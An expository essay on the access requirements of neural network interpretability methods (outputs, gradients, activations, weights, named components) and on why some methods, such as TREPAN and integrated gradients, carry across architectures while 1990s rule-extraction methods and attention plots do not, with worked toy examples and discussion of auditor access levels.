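# Access Requirements and the Portability of Neural Network Analysis Methods

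## What an analysis method can read from a neural network

Neural network analysis methods are procedures for finding out how a trained network turns its inputs into its outputs. They can show, for instance, which pixels of an X-ray mattered to a diagnosis, or whether a language model's internal state contains the right answer when its reply is wrong. Some of these methods have outlived the kind of network they were invented for. In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) applied three tools from research on the transformer, the design behind most large language models, to Mamba and RWKV, two newer designs that process text quite differently. The tools worked largely unchanged. Other methods went out of use along with the networks they were applied to. Explaining this difference has to start from what a network contains and what a method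 can get out of it.

### Layers, weights, activations, gradients

A neural network is a long calculation in stages, and the stages are its layers. A plain layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector) x and computes

h = σ(Wx + b)

Here W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and σ is a simple non-linear function such as the rectifier, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and offsets, which then stay the same for every input. The vector h is the layer's activation and changes with the input. More generally, an activation is any number or vector that a part of the network computes for a given input. A unit is one entry of such a vector. A network's architecture is the kinds of layer it has and how they connect.

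People often call a unit a "neuron", but the word's meaning varies. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that it can refer to a single dimension of any activation, but uses it for the entries in the middle of a transformer's feed-forward layers (the non-attention layers, which most papers call MLPs). Two papers about "neurons" may therefore be about different values in the network.

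A gradient measures how fast a network's output, or its loss (a score of how wrong the output is), changes when something else changes slightly. For example, suppose a network has a single unit with input x = 2 and weight w = 3, so the unit's activation is h = 6. The output is half the activation, y = 3. The gradient of y with respect to the input x is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, meaning that a slight rise in x raises y by 1.5 times as much. The gradient is 0.5 with respect to the activation h and 2 × 0.5 = 1 with respect to the weight w. In a real network, the backpropagation algorithm computes all of these gradients in one pass from the output back to the input. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) points out that the output is a differentiable function of inputs, activations and parameters (the weights and offsets), so the same technique applies to all three.

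### Parts that only some architectures have

Every modern neural network has layers, weights, activations and gradients. A component is a named part that exists only in some architectures. Five components recur in the history of analysis methods, and the residual stream and recurrent state are the two most widespread.

Convolutional networks, for years the usual choice for images, slide small grids of weights called filters across the image. Each filter computes one activation at each position, producing a map of where its pattern occurs. Pooling then shrinks the map, typically by keeping only the largest value in each small patch.

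A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory vector forward. At every step it computes gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1. It multiplies the old memory, the new content and the output by these gates, entry by entry, so a 0 blocks an entry and a 1 lets it through.

Transformers hold a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) and move information between tokens with attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each attention layer. For each token, a head computes a set of proportions over the tokens, called the attention pattern, and sums transformed copies of their vectors, weighted by those proportions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that these are two separable operations. The pattern, A = softmax(xᵀW_QᵀW_K x), determines which tokens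 information comes from, and the matrix product W_O W_V determines what the head copies and in what form.

The head adds its result to a running vector, the residual stream, from which every later block (in a transformer, one attention layer plus one feed-forward layer) takes its input. Thus h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ)), where h(ℓ) is the stream entering block ℓ and F is what that block contributes. Elhage and colleagues called the stream a communication channel. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) builds on that description, treating the stream in a standard transformer as the only route by which components affect one another across layers and positions. Elhage and colleagues also noted that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The stream's individual entries therefore have no special status, which complicates studying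 it unit by unit.

State-space models such as Mamba return to processing a sequence step by step. Each block keeps a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that it updates at every token. Mamba also has a residual stream, so information can travel up through the layers in the stream and along the text in the state. Paulo and colleagues, who experimented with both paths, count two state tensors in each Mamba block, one for a small convolution and one for the state-space part itself.

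### Seven levels of access

A method's access requirement is what it must be able to read or change in a network in order to run. Most methods fall under one of seven levels, listed here roughly from least to most access: outputs, input gradients, reading activations, changing activations, weight gradients, weights, and named components.

Some analysis methods only require the ability to submit inputs and record outputs. Permutation feature importance, described in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, needs no other access to the model. The analyst shuffles one input feature across a dataset, gets the model's predictions again and measures how much the error grows. Outputs can be more or less detailed. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) distinguishes plain sampling, where the researcher sees the model's reply, from access to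 the logits, the raw scores that the model gives to every possible next token.

Some methods read input gradients. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) explains that a pixel or word matters to a prediction if altering it slightly changes the output a lot. For images, a saliency map shades each pixel by the size of its gradient. The network must be differentiable, and someone must run the backward pass, but the analyst doesn't need to look at any layer in between. Because a word can't be altered slightly, methods for text take the gradient with respect to the embedding, the vector into which the network first converts each token.

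Reading activations requires access to the network's internals. The standard example is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true or a word is plural, from the activations at a chosen place. Choosing that place is part of the method, and for a language model it means choosing a layer and a token position. The researcher usually tries several.

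A method may also intervene on a network by setting an activation to a chosen value and observing what changes downstream. In activation patching, the subject of *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the researcher saves an activation from a run on one input and inserts it into a run on another. An intervention directly tests whether the rest of the network uses the information in a layer, whereas a probe can detect information that goes unused.

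Weight gradients connect a network to its training. Training adjusts the weights in small steps against the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, so the weight gradient for a given example indicates how training on that example would change the network. Influence functions use this to estimate which training examples contributed most to a particular prediction. They require more than most methods do. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) lists second derivatives and the training data among their requirements.

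Some methods read the weights without running any input through the network. In the simplest case, from Elhage and colleagues, a transformer has no layers between its embedding matrix W_E, which turns tokens into vectors, and its unembedding matrix W_U, which turns vectors into scores for the next token. The product W_U W_E is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry approximates how likely one token is to follow another. This product is also a term in the equations for larger transformers, where it seems to capture pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". *TDHook* (2025), a paper on interpretability software, puts weights-based methods in their own class and describes their purpose as independence from data.

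The last group of methods addresses a component by name, such as the attention pattern of a given head, the forget gate at a given step, or the maps from the final convolutional layer. Plotting attention patterns is the familiar example. An attention pattern is just another activation, so the extra requirement is a structural assumption that the network has attention heads. The Alan Turing Institute's *access to model internals* listing, part of a catalogue of analysis techniques, separates access from structure. The access requirement is the heading for all 13 techniques, each of which needs gradients, weights or activations, and a separate column lists the kinds of model each technique suits. That column lists neural networks in general for saliency maps, only convolutional networks for Grad-CAM (a heat-map method for images), and only transformers for attention visualisation.

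### Where the order breaks down

Madsen and colleagues ranked about two dozen methods by how much information each uses, from methods that only evaluate the model, through those that use gradients or the embedding matrix, to those specific to one architecture. They called their ranking inexact, and the same caution applies to the seven levels above.

Neighbouring access levels overlap, because anyone who can query numerical outputs can estimate an input gradient. In the one-unit network, raising the input from 2 to 2.01 raises the output from 3 to 3.015, and dividing the rise of 0.015 by the step of 0.01 gives the gradient of 1.5. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so estimating its gradient this way takes over 150,000 extra queries, while backpropagation takes a single backward pass.

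A more serious problem is that weight gradients and interventions on activations each provide information that the other does not. Suppose the output of the one-unit network is capped at 2. With x = 2, the activation is still 6 and half of it is 3, so the output is held at 2. Every gradient is then zero, including the weight gradient, because no slight change moves the output. Yet setting the activation to 0 lowers the output from 2 to 0, which reveals a dependence that the gradients don't show. This is the saturation problem. One remedy, integrated gradients, described in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual value. Conversely, interventions on activations cannot show how a training example would have moved the weights, because they leave the weights unchanged.

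A researcher can also change an activation without reading it. Bucknall and Trager observe that one can delete part of a computation by setting it to zero, without learning its value. Access to all the weights and the architecture includes the other kinds of access, in the sense that a researcher who has them can run the network and compute every output, activation and gradient. But a method that works from the weights alone does not need any of those quantities.

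### Needs and permissions

So far "access" has meant a technical need, but in debates about the oversight of AI companies it means permission, that is, what a model's owner lets an outsider see or do. The standard terms come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which adapted them from security and software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and analyse outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view inside the model, for example of input embeddings, some activations or the probabilities behind its word choices. White-box access is full access to weights, activations and gradients, plus the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further).

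Casper and colleagues added two categories. Outside-the-box access covers information about a system's development and deployment, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. De facto white-box access lets the auditor run any white-box procedure on the model indirectly, for instance through a programming interface on the developer's servers, but not copy the weights. In their table, these procedures include gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and the study of internal mechanisms.

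Outsiders usually get the least access. Black-box access is typical of current third-party evaluations, according to the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents a public service for research on open models and cites the lack of activations and gradients in commercial interfaces as one reason for creating it.

The terms white-, grey- and black-box access are not used consistently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, criticise the lack of a common framework for describing evaluators' access, and their own use of the terms differs from Casper's, although Casper is a co-author. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, define the terms differently again, for investigations after an incident. Their typical grey-box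 investigator is a firm that deploys someone else's model and has the logs and prompts but no access to the internals.

| What the outsider gets | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | grey-box | grey-box | no explicit place |
| A view of some activations | grey-box | grey-box | white-box |
| Fine-tuning on one's own data | white-box | grey-box | no explicit place |
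| System prompt and deployment details | outside-the-box | a separate scale, "model information" | grey-box |

Madsen and colleagues use "black-box" and "white-box" to describe what a method needs, regardless of whether an outsider or the model's owner runs it. It is clearer to reserve these terms for permissions and to describe a method's needs specifically, for example by saying that it needs input gradients or needs to change activations.

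Permission to access models affects which research gets done. Bucknall and Trager classified 66 papers on AI safety by how their researchers accessed the models. Of the 25 on interpretability, 14 used models from the researchers' own organisation, 9 used openly released ones and 2 mixed several routes. None worked solely through a commercial interface, whereas 5 of the 15 papers on evaluation did. Of twelve researchers interviewed, seven, all academics, said that access often determined whether they pursued a project.

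The data a method needs does not depend on the user's access. A probe requires the activations at some layer, whether the person running it works for the developer or is a member of the public with a chat window. A researcher does not always need permission to see those activations, since a provider could train the probe on the researcher's behalf and return only its accuracy. Full access does not help if the model lacks the component a method reads. A researcher with every weight of a Mamba model still cannot plot attention patterns, because the model has no attention heads.

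## The claim that access requirements explain portability

The case of attention patterns and Mamba seems to suggest that the less a method needs from inside a network, the more kinds of network it will work on. In the 1990s, researchers held a similar view about rule extraction, a family of techniques that turn a trained neural network into if-then rules a person can read, such as "if the patient has at least two of these three symptoms, predict the disease".

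### Translucency and portability in the 1990s

El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first rule-extraction technique to 1988. By the mid-1990s there were enough techniques to need classifying, and Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed the taxonomy that most later surveys used. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, lists the taxonomy's five criteria as the expressive power of the rules, their quality, the complexity of the algorithm, translucency and portability.

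Translucency is how much a technique uses the network's internals. Decompositional techniques derive rules for each hidden and output unit, usually from its weights, and then combine them. Pedagogical techniques treat the network as a black box and extract rules that relate inputs directly to outputs. Eclectic techniques mix the two.

Portability has had a less settled meaning. Duch's undated teaching page *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, which summarises the 1995 survey, doesn't use the word and lists "specialized network training schemes" instead. El Mekkaoui and colleagues use it in two ways. In their table of definitions, a technique is constrained if it needs a modified network or a special training procedure, and unconstrained otherwise. In their text, portable methods make no assumptions about the network and use no internal information. A technique that reads every weight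 of an ordinarily trained network would meet the first definition of portability but not the second. *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) extended the taxonomy to other types of network, such as recurrent ones, so by then the question of what carried over was a practical one.

### Reading the weights: SUBSET and M-of-N

*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives a small example of rule extraction. A network has five inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. Its single output unit switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 9. A rule is a set of input values that guarantees this whatever the other inputs are. Inputs 1 and 2 together contribute 10, which is enough unless input 5 is on and subtracts 4, so one rule is "1 and 2 and not 5". Likewise, "1 and 3 and not 5" is a rule. So is "1 and 2 and 3", because those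 inputs contribute 14, and the sum is still 10 if input 5 is on.

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, ran a search of this kind, called SUBSET, on every hidden and output unit of a network. The rules for output units are written in terms of hidden units, and the rules for hidden units in terms of inputs, so together they describe the whole network. But the number of possible subsets doubles with each extra link into a unit. Even with limits on the search, SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for a network that recognises promoters, short stretches of DNA that start gene expression.

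Many such rules are repetitive. The three rules in Craven's example amount to one: input 1, plus at least two of "input 2", "input 3" and "not input 5". Towell and Shavlik's own method, M-of-N, looks for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions" directly. It works in six steps:

1. Group the links into each unit by the similarity of their weights.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
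3. Remove groups that cannot affect whether the unit switches on, or that never matter for a training example.
4. Retrain the units' thresholds, holding the weights fixed.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weighted conditions.
6. Simplify the rules to get rid of the weights where possible.

In their example, a unit has three links with weights of about 6.1 and four with weights of about 1.1. One heavy link and all four light ones total 10.5, while two heavy links total 12.2. The unit's threshold fell between these totals, so the light links could never affect whether the unit activated, and the unit was reduced to the rule that at least two of the three heavy links must be active.

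On the promoter data, the M-of-N rules agreed with the network on 99% of the training examples, compared with 87% for SUBSET. M-of-N also needs far less computation, which grows roughly with the cube of the number of links, while SUBSET's grows exponentially.

Both methods require every unit to be almost fully on or almost fully off, so that a link carries either its whole weight or nothing. M-of-N also needs weights that fall into groups. Assuming such groups was reasonable for the networks Towell and Shavlik studied, because they had built them by translating existing rules into initial weights, and training left the groups mostly intact. To use the approach on ordinary networks, Craven and Shavlik later had to change the training procedure to encourage weights to cluster.

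### Querying the network: TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik took the opposite approach in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, uses the network as an oracle that can classify any example, and grows a decision tree that imitates its classifications. It doesn't inspect the network's weights or hidden units.

TREPAN begins by having the network label all the training examples. It then repeatedly picks a leaf of the tree to split, choosing the one with the highest value of

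f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the fraction of examples that arrive at leaf n and fidelity(n) is how often the tree agrees with the network on them. A leaf that receives 40% of examples and agrees with the network 90% of the time scores 0.04. One that receives only 10% but agrees half the time scores 0.05, so TREPAN splits that one first.

An ordinary tree learner chooses each split using only the training examples that reach the leaf, and deep in a tree there may be very few. TREPAN can generate more. It draws values for each feature from their distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path to that leaf, and has the network label the results. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples per split. It finds the best test on a single feature and then tries to improve it by adding conditions, which produces M-of-N tests like Towell and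 Shavlik's. TREPAN stops splitting a leaf once nearly all its examples belong to one class, and a size limit (15 splits in the experiments) keeps the tree readable.

On four data sets, Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns trees directly from the data. All figures are percentages on test examples.

| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
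|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The 85.7% for promoters is not comparable with the 99% for M-of-N, because the 99% was measured on training examples from a smaller data set, using networks built from rules.

TREPAN places no requirements on the network's architecture or its training. Craven and Shavlik pointed out that it could extract trees from other opaque systems, such as classifiers that label an input by finding the nearest known example. In his thesis, Craven also applied it to ensembles of networks, a network that predicted exchange rates and one that controlled elevators.

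### Less looking inside, more portability

Al Iqbal (2011) stated the contrast in general terms in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, writing that decompositional methods are not portable across network types, while pedagogical ones work on many architectures and even on other kinds of learner. Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, following Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, extends the principle to all explanation methods, stating that the less a method relies on a model's internals, the more models it can handle. Molnar (2022) adds in *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* that if a method needs only the prediction function, its user can replace the model with a better one and keep the method.

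Support vector machines are a fairly severe test of the idea because they aren't neural networks. They classify examples by finding a boundary that separates the classes by as wide a margin as possible. Diederich describes a pedagogical procedure that uses no information about how they work. It trains the machine on part of the data, then trains a decision tree on the machine's predictions for the rest. For a machine that identified the author of news articles, a variant of this procedure produced seven rules with 17 conditions in total, and the tree misclassified only 2.3% of its training cases.

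A method can run on a new kind of model without explaining it well. The tree learner could not handle thousands of word counts, so Diederich and colleagues gave it only the first 200. On a harder task, classifying the emotional content of articles, the tree misclassified nearly all the positive examples in cross-validation, though only 8 of the 120 examples were positive.

Diederich also reports that most studies of rule extraction from support vector machines were decompositional. So although a portable method was available, many researchers preferred to build new ones around the parts of the new model. Al Iqbal gives some reason for this preference, objecting that pedagogical methods cannot take full advantage of what the network has learned in its structure, and that they amount to learning the same thing twice. If so, one could train the decision tree on the original data and skip the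 network. TREPAN's results partly answer this objection, because its trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant.

Craven noticed a related trade-off among the methods that preceded TREPAN. The most general methods scaled worst to large problems, and the efficient ones made the most assumptions. For example, Alexander and Mozer's technique could search a huge space of M-of-N rules quickly, but it required sigmoid units (whose output rises in an S-shaped curve), discrete inputs, and hidden units that each represented something recognisable.

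### Depth of access and structural assumptions

The same principle has since become an argument about research priorities in AI safety. If the first dangerously capable AI system has an architecture that nobody uses today, much of what researchers have learned about attention heads might not apply to it. A method that only changes inputs and observes outputs would still work, just as it would on a decision tree or a person answering questions. The strength of this argument depends on how likely such a change of architecture is and how hard it would be to adapt existing methods.

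A method that looks inside a network can also be portable, because it need not depend on one particular design. Any such method assumes something about the network's structure, but some assumptions are less specific than others. For example, the assumption that units' outputs never fall when their inputs rise holds for many more networks than the assumption that layer 5 has twelve attention heads.

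Validity interval analysis, described in Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, is a good example from the 1990s. It assigns each unit an interval in which its activation must lie, then uses the weights to narrow these intervals, working forwards and backwards through the network. To test a rule, it assumes that the rule's conditions hold but the network gives the opposite answer. A contradiction between the intervals then proves the rule.

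Craven's five-input network illustrates the reasoning. The rule "1 and 2 and not 5" allows inputs 3 and 4 to take any value between 0 and 1. The weighted sum then lies between 10 and 14, which is always above 9, so the output unit cannot be off and the rule holds.

Thrun's method needs every weight in the network, which is about as much access as a method can require, but it needs no special training or particular layout. Thrun noted that it also applies to partially connected and recurrent networks, though he did not test it on recurrent ones. Its main structural assumption is that each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a function that never decreases. Rectifiers meet this assumption, so the method could have still worked after the later move from sigmoid units to rectifiers. It would not carry over unchanged to a transformer, because attention layers multiply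 activations by proportions that depend on activations, which makes the constraints nonlinear.

SUBSET is a useful comparison because it needs the same weights but assumes much more about the units. A rectifier can output any positive number, so "almost on or almost off" doesn't describe it, and the search for subsets is no longer justified. *NN2Rules* (2022) notes that existing decompositional methods assumed a single hidden layer and sigmoid units. Adding layers and changing the activation function was therefore enough to make many of them inapplicable, though this was a smaller change than the one from LSTMs to transformers.

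Al Iqbal's own method, HERETIC, is similar. It reads the activation of every unit and fits a small decision tree to each unit. Because a decision tree can approximate any function, the network can have any number of layers, lack some connections, and to some extent be recurrent. HERETIC's limitation is that training must make each unit's sigmoid so steep that the unit behaves like a switch.

Depth of access is how much a method reads or changes inside the network, while a structural assumption is something the method takes for granted about how the network is built. The two tend to go together, since a method can hardly make detailed assumptions about parts it never touches. This is why the textbook principle works as a rule of thumb, though it can mislead in individual cases. Low-access methods also make assumptions. TREPAN's tests on single features make sense for a voting record, where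 each feature is a vote, but a tree that tests individual pixels of a photograph would explain very little, whatever the network's architecture.

Portability in principle also has little value if a method is impractical. In Thrun's experiment with a robot arm, 10,000 rules covered only 84.4% of the possible joint positions. In notes on the method, Duch describes its rules as numerous and too specific, and asks whether anyone had used it much.

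### The argument in four premises

The access explanation can now be written out as an argument about the whole history of analysis methods:

1. Methods that need only outputs, gradients or activations went on working on architectures that came after the ones they were invented for.
2. Methods tied to a particular component did not, unless someone re-derived them.
3. Each new architecture kept supplying outputs, gradients and activations, while it replaced components.
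4. No rival explanation accounts for this pattern as well.

The conclusion is that a method's access requirement is the main reason why it was or was not portable.

The claim that access requirements explain portability is an inference to the best explanation, so it could be wrong even if the pattern is real. TREPAN, for example, needs only a network's outputs, which fits the claim. But it also applies decision-tree learning, a well-understood statistical procedure, to data that happen to come from a network. Either fact might explain its portability, and one example is not enough to tell which.

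The argument rests mainly on the claim that new architectures kept supplying the same quantities, which would explain why methods carried over. Every model has outputs, because it would be useless without them. Convolutional networks, LSTMs, transformers and Mamba models all learn by backpropagation, which requires gradients, so gradients remain available when the architecture changes. Any model that computes in stages has activations. A future system that learned in some other way might have no usable gradients, and gradient methods would then fail on it while output-only methods would still work.

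Weights are a problem for the access explanation. All of these architectures have them, so methods that read weights should have carried across too. Thrun's method suggests that some could have, but SUBSET could not. The explanation therefore also has to appeal to methods' structural assumptions. A defender can reply that needing a named component was always an access requirement, but a definition that broad brings the explanation close to the truism that a method for analysing filters fails where there are no filters. The explanation is more interesting as a claim about what stays constant between architectures, and about how much of the record this accounts for.

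"Went on working" could mean that a method still ran or that its results were still informative. Srinivas (2021), in *Gradient-based Methods for Deep Model Interpretability*, observes that gradients describe a model's local behaviour whatever its architecture, and asks why input gradients should tell us anything useful. His answer, for a subset of gradient-based saliency maps, is that they depend on an implicit model of the input distribution and are informative when this matches the real distribution. Access to gradients does not ensure such a match, so a gradient method can run on any differentiable network and still produce meaningless maps on some of them.

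A portable method may still go unused. Craven and Shavlik (1999), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that after nearly a decade of active work, rule extraction had not had the impact it should have had. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found 89 papers worth reviewing. Many date from the 1990s, after which there was a decline and then a recent revival. They suggest that the decline may have followed a loss of interest in neural networks generally. If so, TREPAN's modest access requirements could not have protected it from that decline. The access explanation covers whether a method can move to a new architecture, not whether anyone will move it.

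### Two networks that compute the same function

A small example shows why access should matter at all. Networks A and B each take two inputs and use rectifier units, written ReLU.

Network A has one hidden unit:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = 6a

Network B has two:

b₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂), b₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = 2b₁ + 2b₂

Since b₁ is always twice b₂, network B outputs 4b₂ + 2b₂ = 6b₂, the same as network A. The two networks are wired differently but give the same output for every input.

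For the input (3, 1), the hidden unit in A has activation 2 and the output is 12. In B, the hidden units have activations 4 and 2, and the output is 8 + 4 = 12. The gradient with respect to the inputs is (6, −6) in both. Setting x₁ to 0, a simple form of occlusion (blanking out part of an input to see what changes), reduces both outputs to 0.

Deleting the first hidden unit by setting its activation to 0 reduces the output of A from 12 to 0, but the output of B only from 12 to 4. A researcher who studied A in this way would conclude that the first hidden unit carries the whole computation. In B, the same procedure attributes two thirds of the output to that unit, and the researcher must also account for a second unit.

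| At input (3, 1) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 12 | 12 |
| Input gradient | (6, −6) | (6, −6) |
| Output with x₁ set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden activations | 2 | 4 and 2 |
| Output with the first hidden unit deleted | 0 | 4 |

Outputs and input gradients depend only on the function that a network computes, while results about individual units depend on how the network computes it. This explains why, as Craven complained, decompositional rule extraction tends to produce larger rule sets for larger networks even when the larger network has learned nothing more complicated. A unit-by-unit method has to describe one hidden unit in A and two in B.

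Activations are an intermediate case. The two networks have different hidden activations, but both hidden layers contain x₁ − x₂ whenever it is positive, so a linear probe could recover it from either. Interventions on the whole layer also give the same result. If we run each network on (5, 1), save the hidden layer and insert it into the run on (3, 1), both outputs become 24. This is expected, because all the information in these networks passes through the hidden layer, so replacing the whole layer has to reproduce the other run's output. But it suggests why methods that treat a layer as a whole might be more portable than methods that single out units. Portability is not guaranteed for activations as it is for outputs, because two networks that compute the same function may have different numbers of layers, and then it may be unclear which layers correspond.

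Sundararajan, Taly and Yan turned this independence from wiring into a formal requirement in 2017, in the paper that introduced integrated gradients. They called it implementation invariance: if two networks give equal outputs for all inputs, a method that assigns credit to the inputs should assign the same credit in both. Their own method satisfies it. For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′ (a neutral input such as all zeros), the credit for feature i is

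IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

This is the feature's change from the baseline multiplied by its average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. With the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), the gradient is (6, −6) at every point on the line after the start. Feature 1 therefore gets 3 × 6 = 18 and feature 2 gets 1 × (−6) = −6. These credits add up to 12, the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. The formula does not refer to hidden units, so A and B get identical results.

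Backpropagation passes through the hidden units to compute these gradients, but the chain rule makes their contributions add up to the same total. In B, the gradient for x₁ is 2 × 2 through the first unit plus 2 × 1 through the second, or 6. Methods that replace the gradient with their own rule at each layer, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, lose this guarantee in general.

Implementation invariance concerns two networks that compute the same function, so it differs from portability. A transformer and the LSTM it replaces compute different functions, and no theorem ensures that a method useful on one will be useful on the other. Both properties arise because the method is defined entirely in terms of inputs and outputs, or of gradients between them, so its definition doesn't refer to anything that a new architecture could remove.

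The invariance also has a drawback. Removing a single unit disables this computation in A but not in B, and an engineer cannot determine from outputs or input gradients which of the two networks they have.

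## What counts as a method carrying across architectures

People who report that a method carried over to a new architecture may mean that it runs, that its output has the expected form, that the output is true of the new network, or that researchers learn something from it. For example, input gradients are easy to compute on networks A and B but don't show how the two differ, so whether gradients "work" there depends on which of these one means.

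### Four senses and a test for each

Suppose a researcher has trained probes on a transformer to predict whether a film review is positive or negative, and wants to do the same with a Mamba model.

To test whether a method runs on a new network, the researcher applies it without changing its rules. A probe runs on a Mamba model because the model has activations, but plotting attention patterns fails at the first step because the model has no attention.

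The researcher can check whether the output has the expected form by showing it to a colleague who knows the method, without revealing which network it came from, and asking whether anything looks wrong. For example, a probe's output would look normal if its accuracy were well above chance. This test can mislead, because output that looks normal may still be worthless, and a network that works differently may produce strange output that is accurate.

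Researchers can test whether the conclusion they draw from a method's output is true by deriving a prediction from it and checking that prediction by other means. If a probe has found the direction in activation space that the model uses to represent sentiment, then pushing the activations along that direction should change the model's own judgement of a review. Researchers can also try the method on a network whose workings they already know, such as a toy network with handcrafted weights, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes.

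Whether a method carries across architectures depends largely on how strong a conclusion is drawn from it. For the one-unit network whose output is capped at 2, "the gradient is zero" is true but "the output does not depend on the input" is false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper arguing for stricter statistics in the field, treats measuring one quantity and making a claim about another as a separate kind of error. In its example, a researcher shows that a simple classifier can read a concept from the activations, then reports that the network computes the concept.

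Usefulness is the hardest to establish. The test is whether researchers can now predict, repair or control something they couldn't before, or can do so with fewer resources. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether methods support practical safety tasks such as detecting deception, and whether people could do those tasks just as well without them. They also propose five dimensions for evaluating methods: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. The first four concern whether a method's findings are true, and only human interpretability bears directly on whether anyone learns anything from them.

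### Running a method again and transferring a finding

A method is a procedure, and a finding is something a researcher learns about a particular network by following it. A researcher who trains a new probe on Mamba carries over only the method. Concluding that Mamba represents sentiment in its middle layers because a transformer did, or applying a direction found in one model's activations to another model, carries over a finding.

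Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for two models to have "the same" mechanism. The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so a finding like "layer 3, head 1 does this" cannot carry over to another model. Trott proposes five ways mechanisms might correspond. They might perform the same function, appear at a similar point in training, occupy a similar position, interact similarly with other parts of the model, or correspond to similar regions of weight space.

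Trott tested some of these on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The score for a head h on a sentence of n tokens is

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that token i gives to the token before it. In a four-token sentence with shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the score is 0.7. Trott computed the scores throughout training for nine training runs of each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open transformers. In all four sizes, strong heads of this kind tended to emerge after around 1,000 steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their position in the network varied much more. The method ran every time, and the finding about timing held up better than the finding about place.

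All of these models were transformers that differed only in size and random starting point. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares models that differ more, using a similarity score for their activations with a maximum of 1. The score averaged 0.875 in layers before the models reach a decision and 0.274 in layers after it. The paper predicts that findings about early processing should generalise across architectures and that findings about late-layer reasoning probably will not. This prediction is based on similarity, but models with similar activations may not use them in the same way. The paper also reports that some shared features have no causal effect on the models' answers.

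The same paper gives an example of how a small architectural change can affect a finding. Intervening on the most influential attention head flipped the outcome in 43% to 63% of cases in models with standard attention, but in 20% of cases in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share some of their weights. The intervention ran on both designs, but a researcher who had studied only the older, standard design would have overestimated how much a single head matters in the newer one.

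Conversely, a finding may carry across architectures even when the method does not. Trott's score has no meaning for a Mamba model, which has no attention patterns. But Mamba may well have some mechanism for using the previous token, since this helps with predicting the next one, and researchers could look for it with another method. The access explanation is only about methods, so evidence that two architectures have similar mechanisms supports it only indirectly, by making it more likely that a method's usual interpretation still holds.

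### The triviality objection

A critic can object that the access explanation is empty. If X is everything a method needs, then by definition the method will run on any network that supplies X. Probes need activations and Mamba has activations, so probes run on Mamba, and we can know this without studying the history of the field. The explanation also seems impossible to refute. If a method failed on a new architecture, defenders of the explanation could always say that the method must have needed something more than X.

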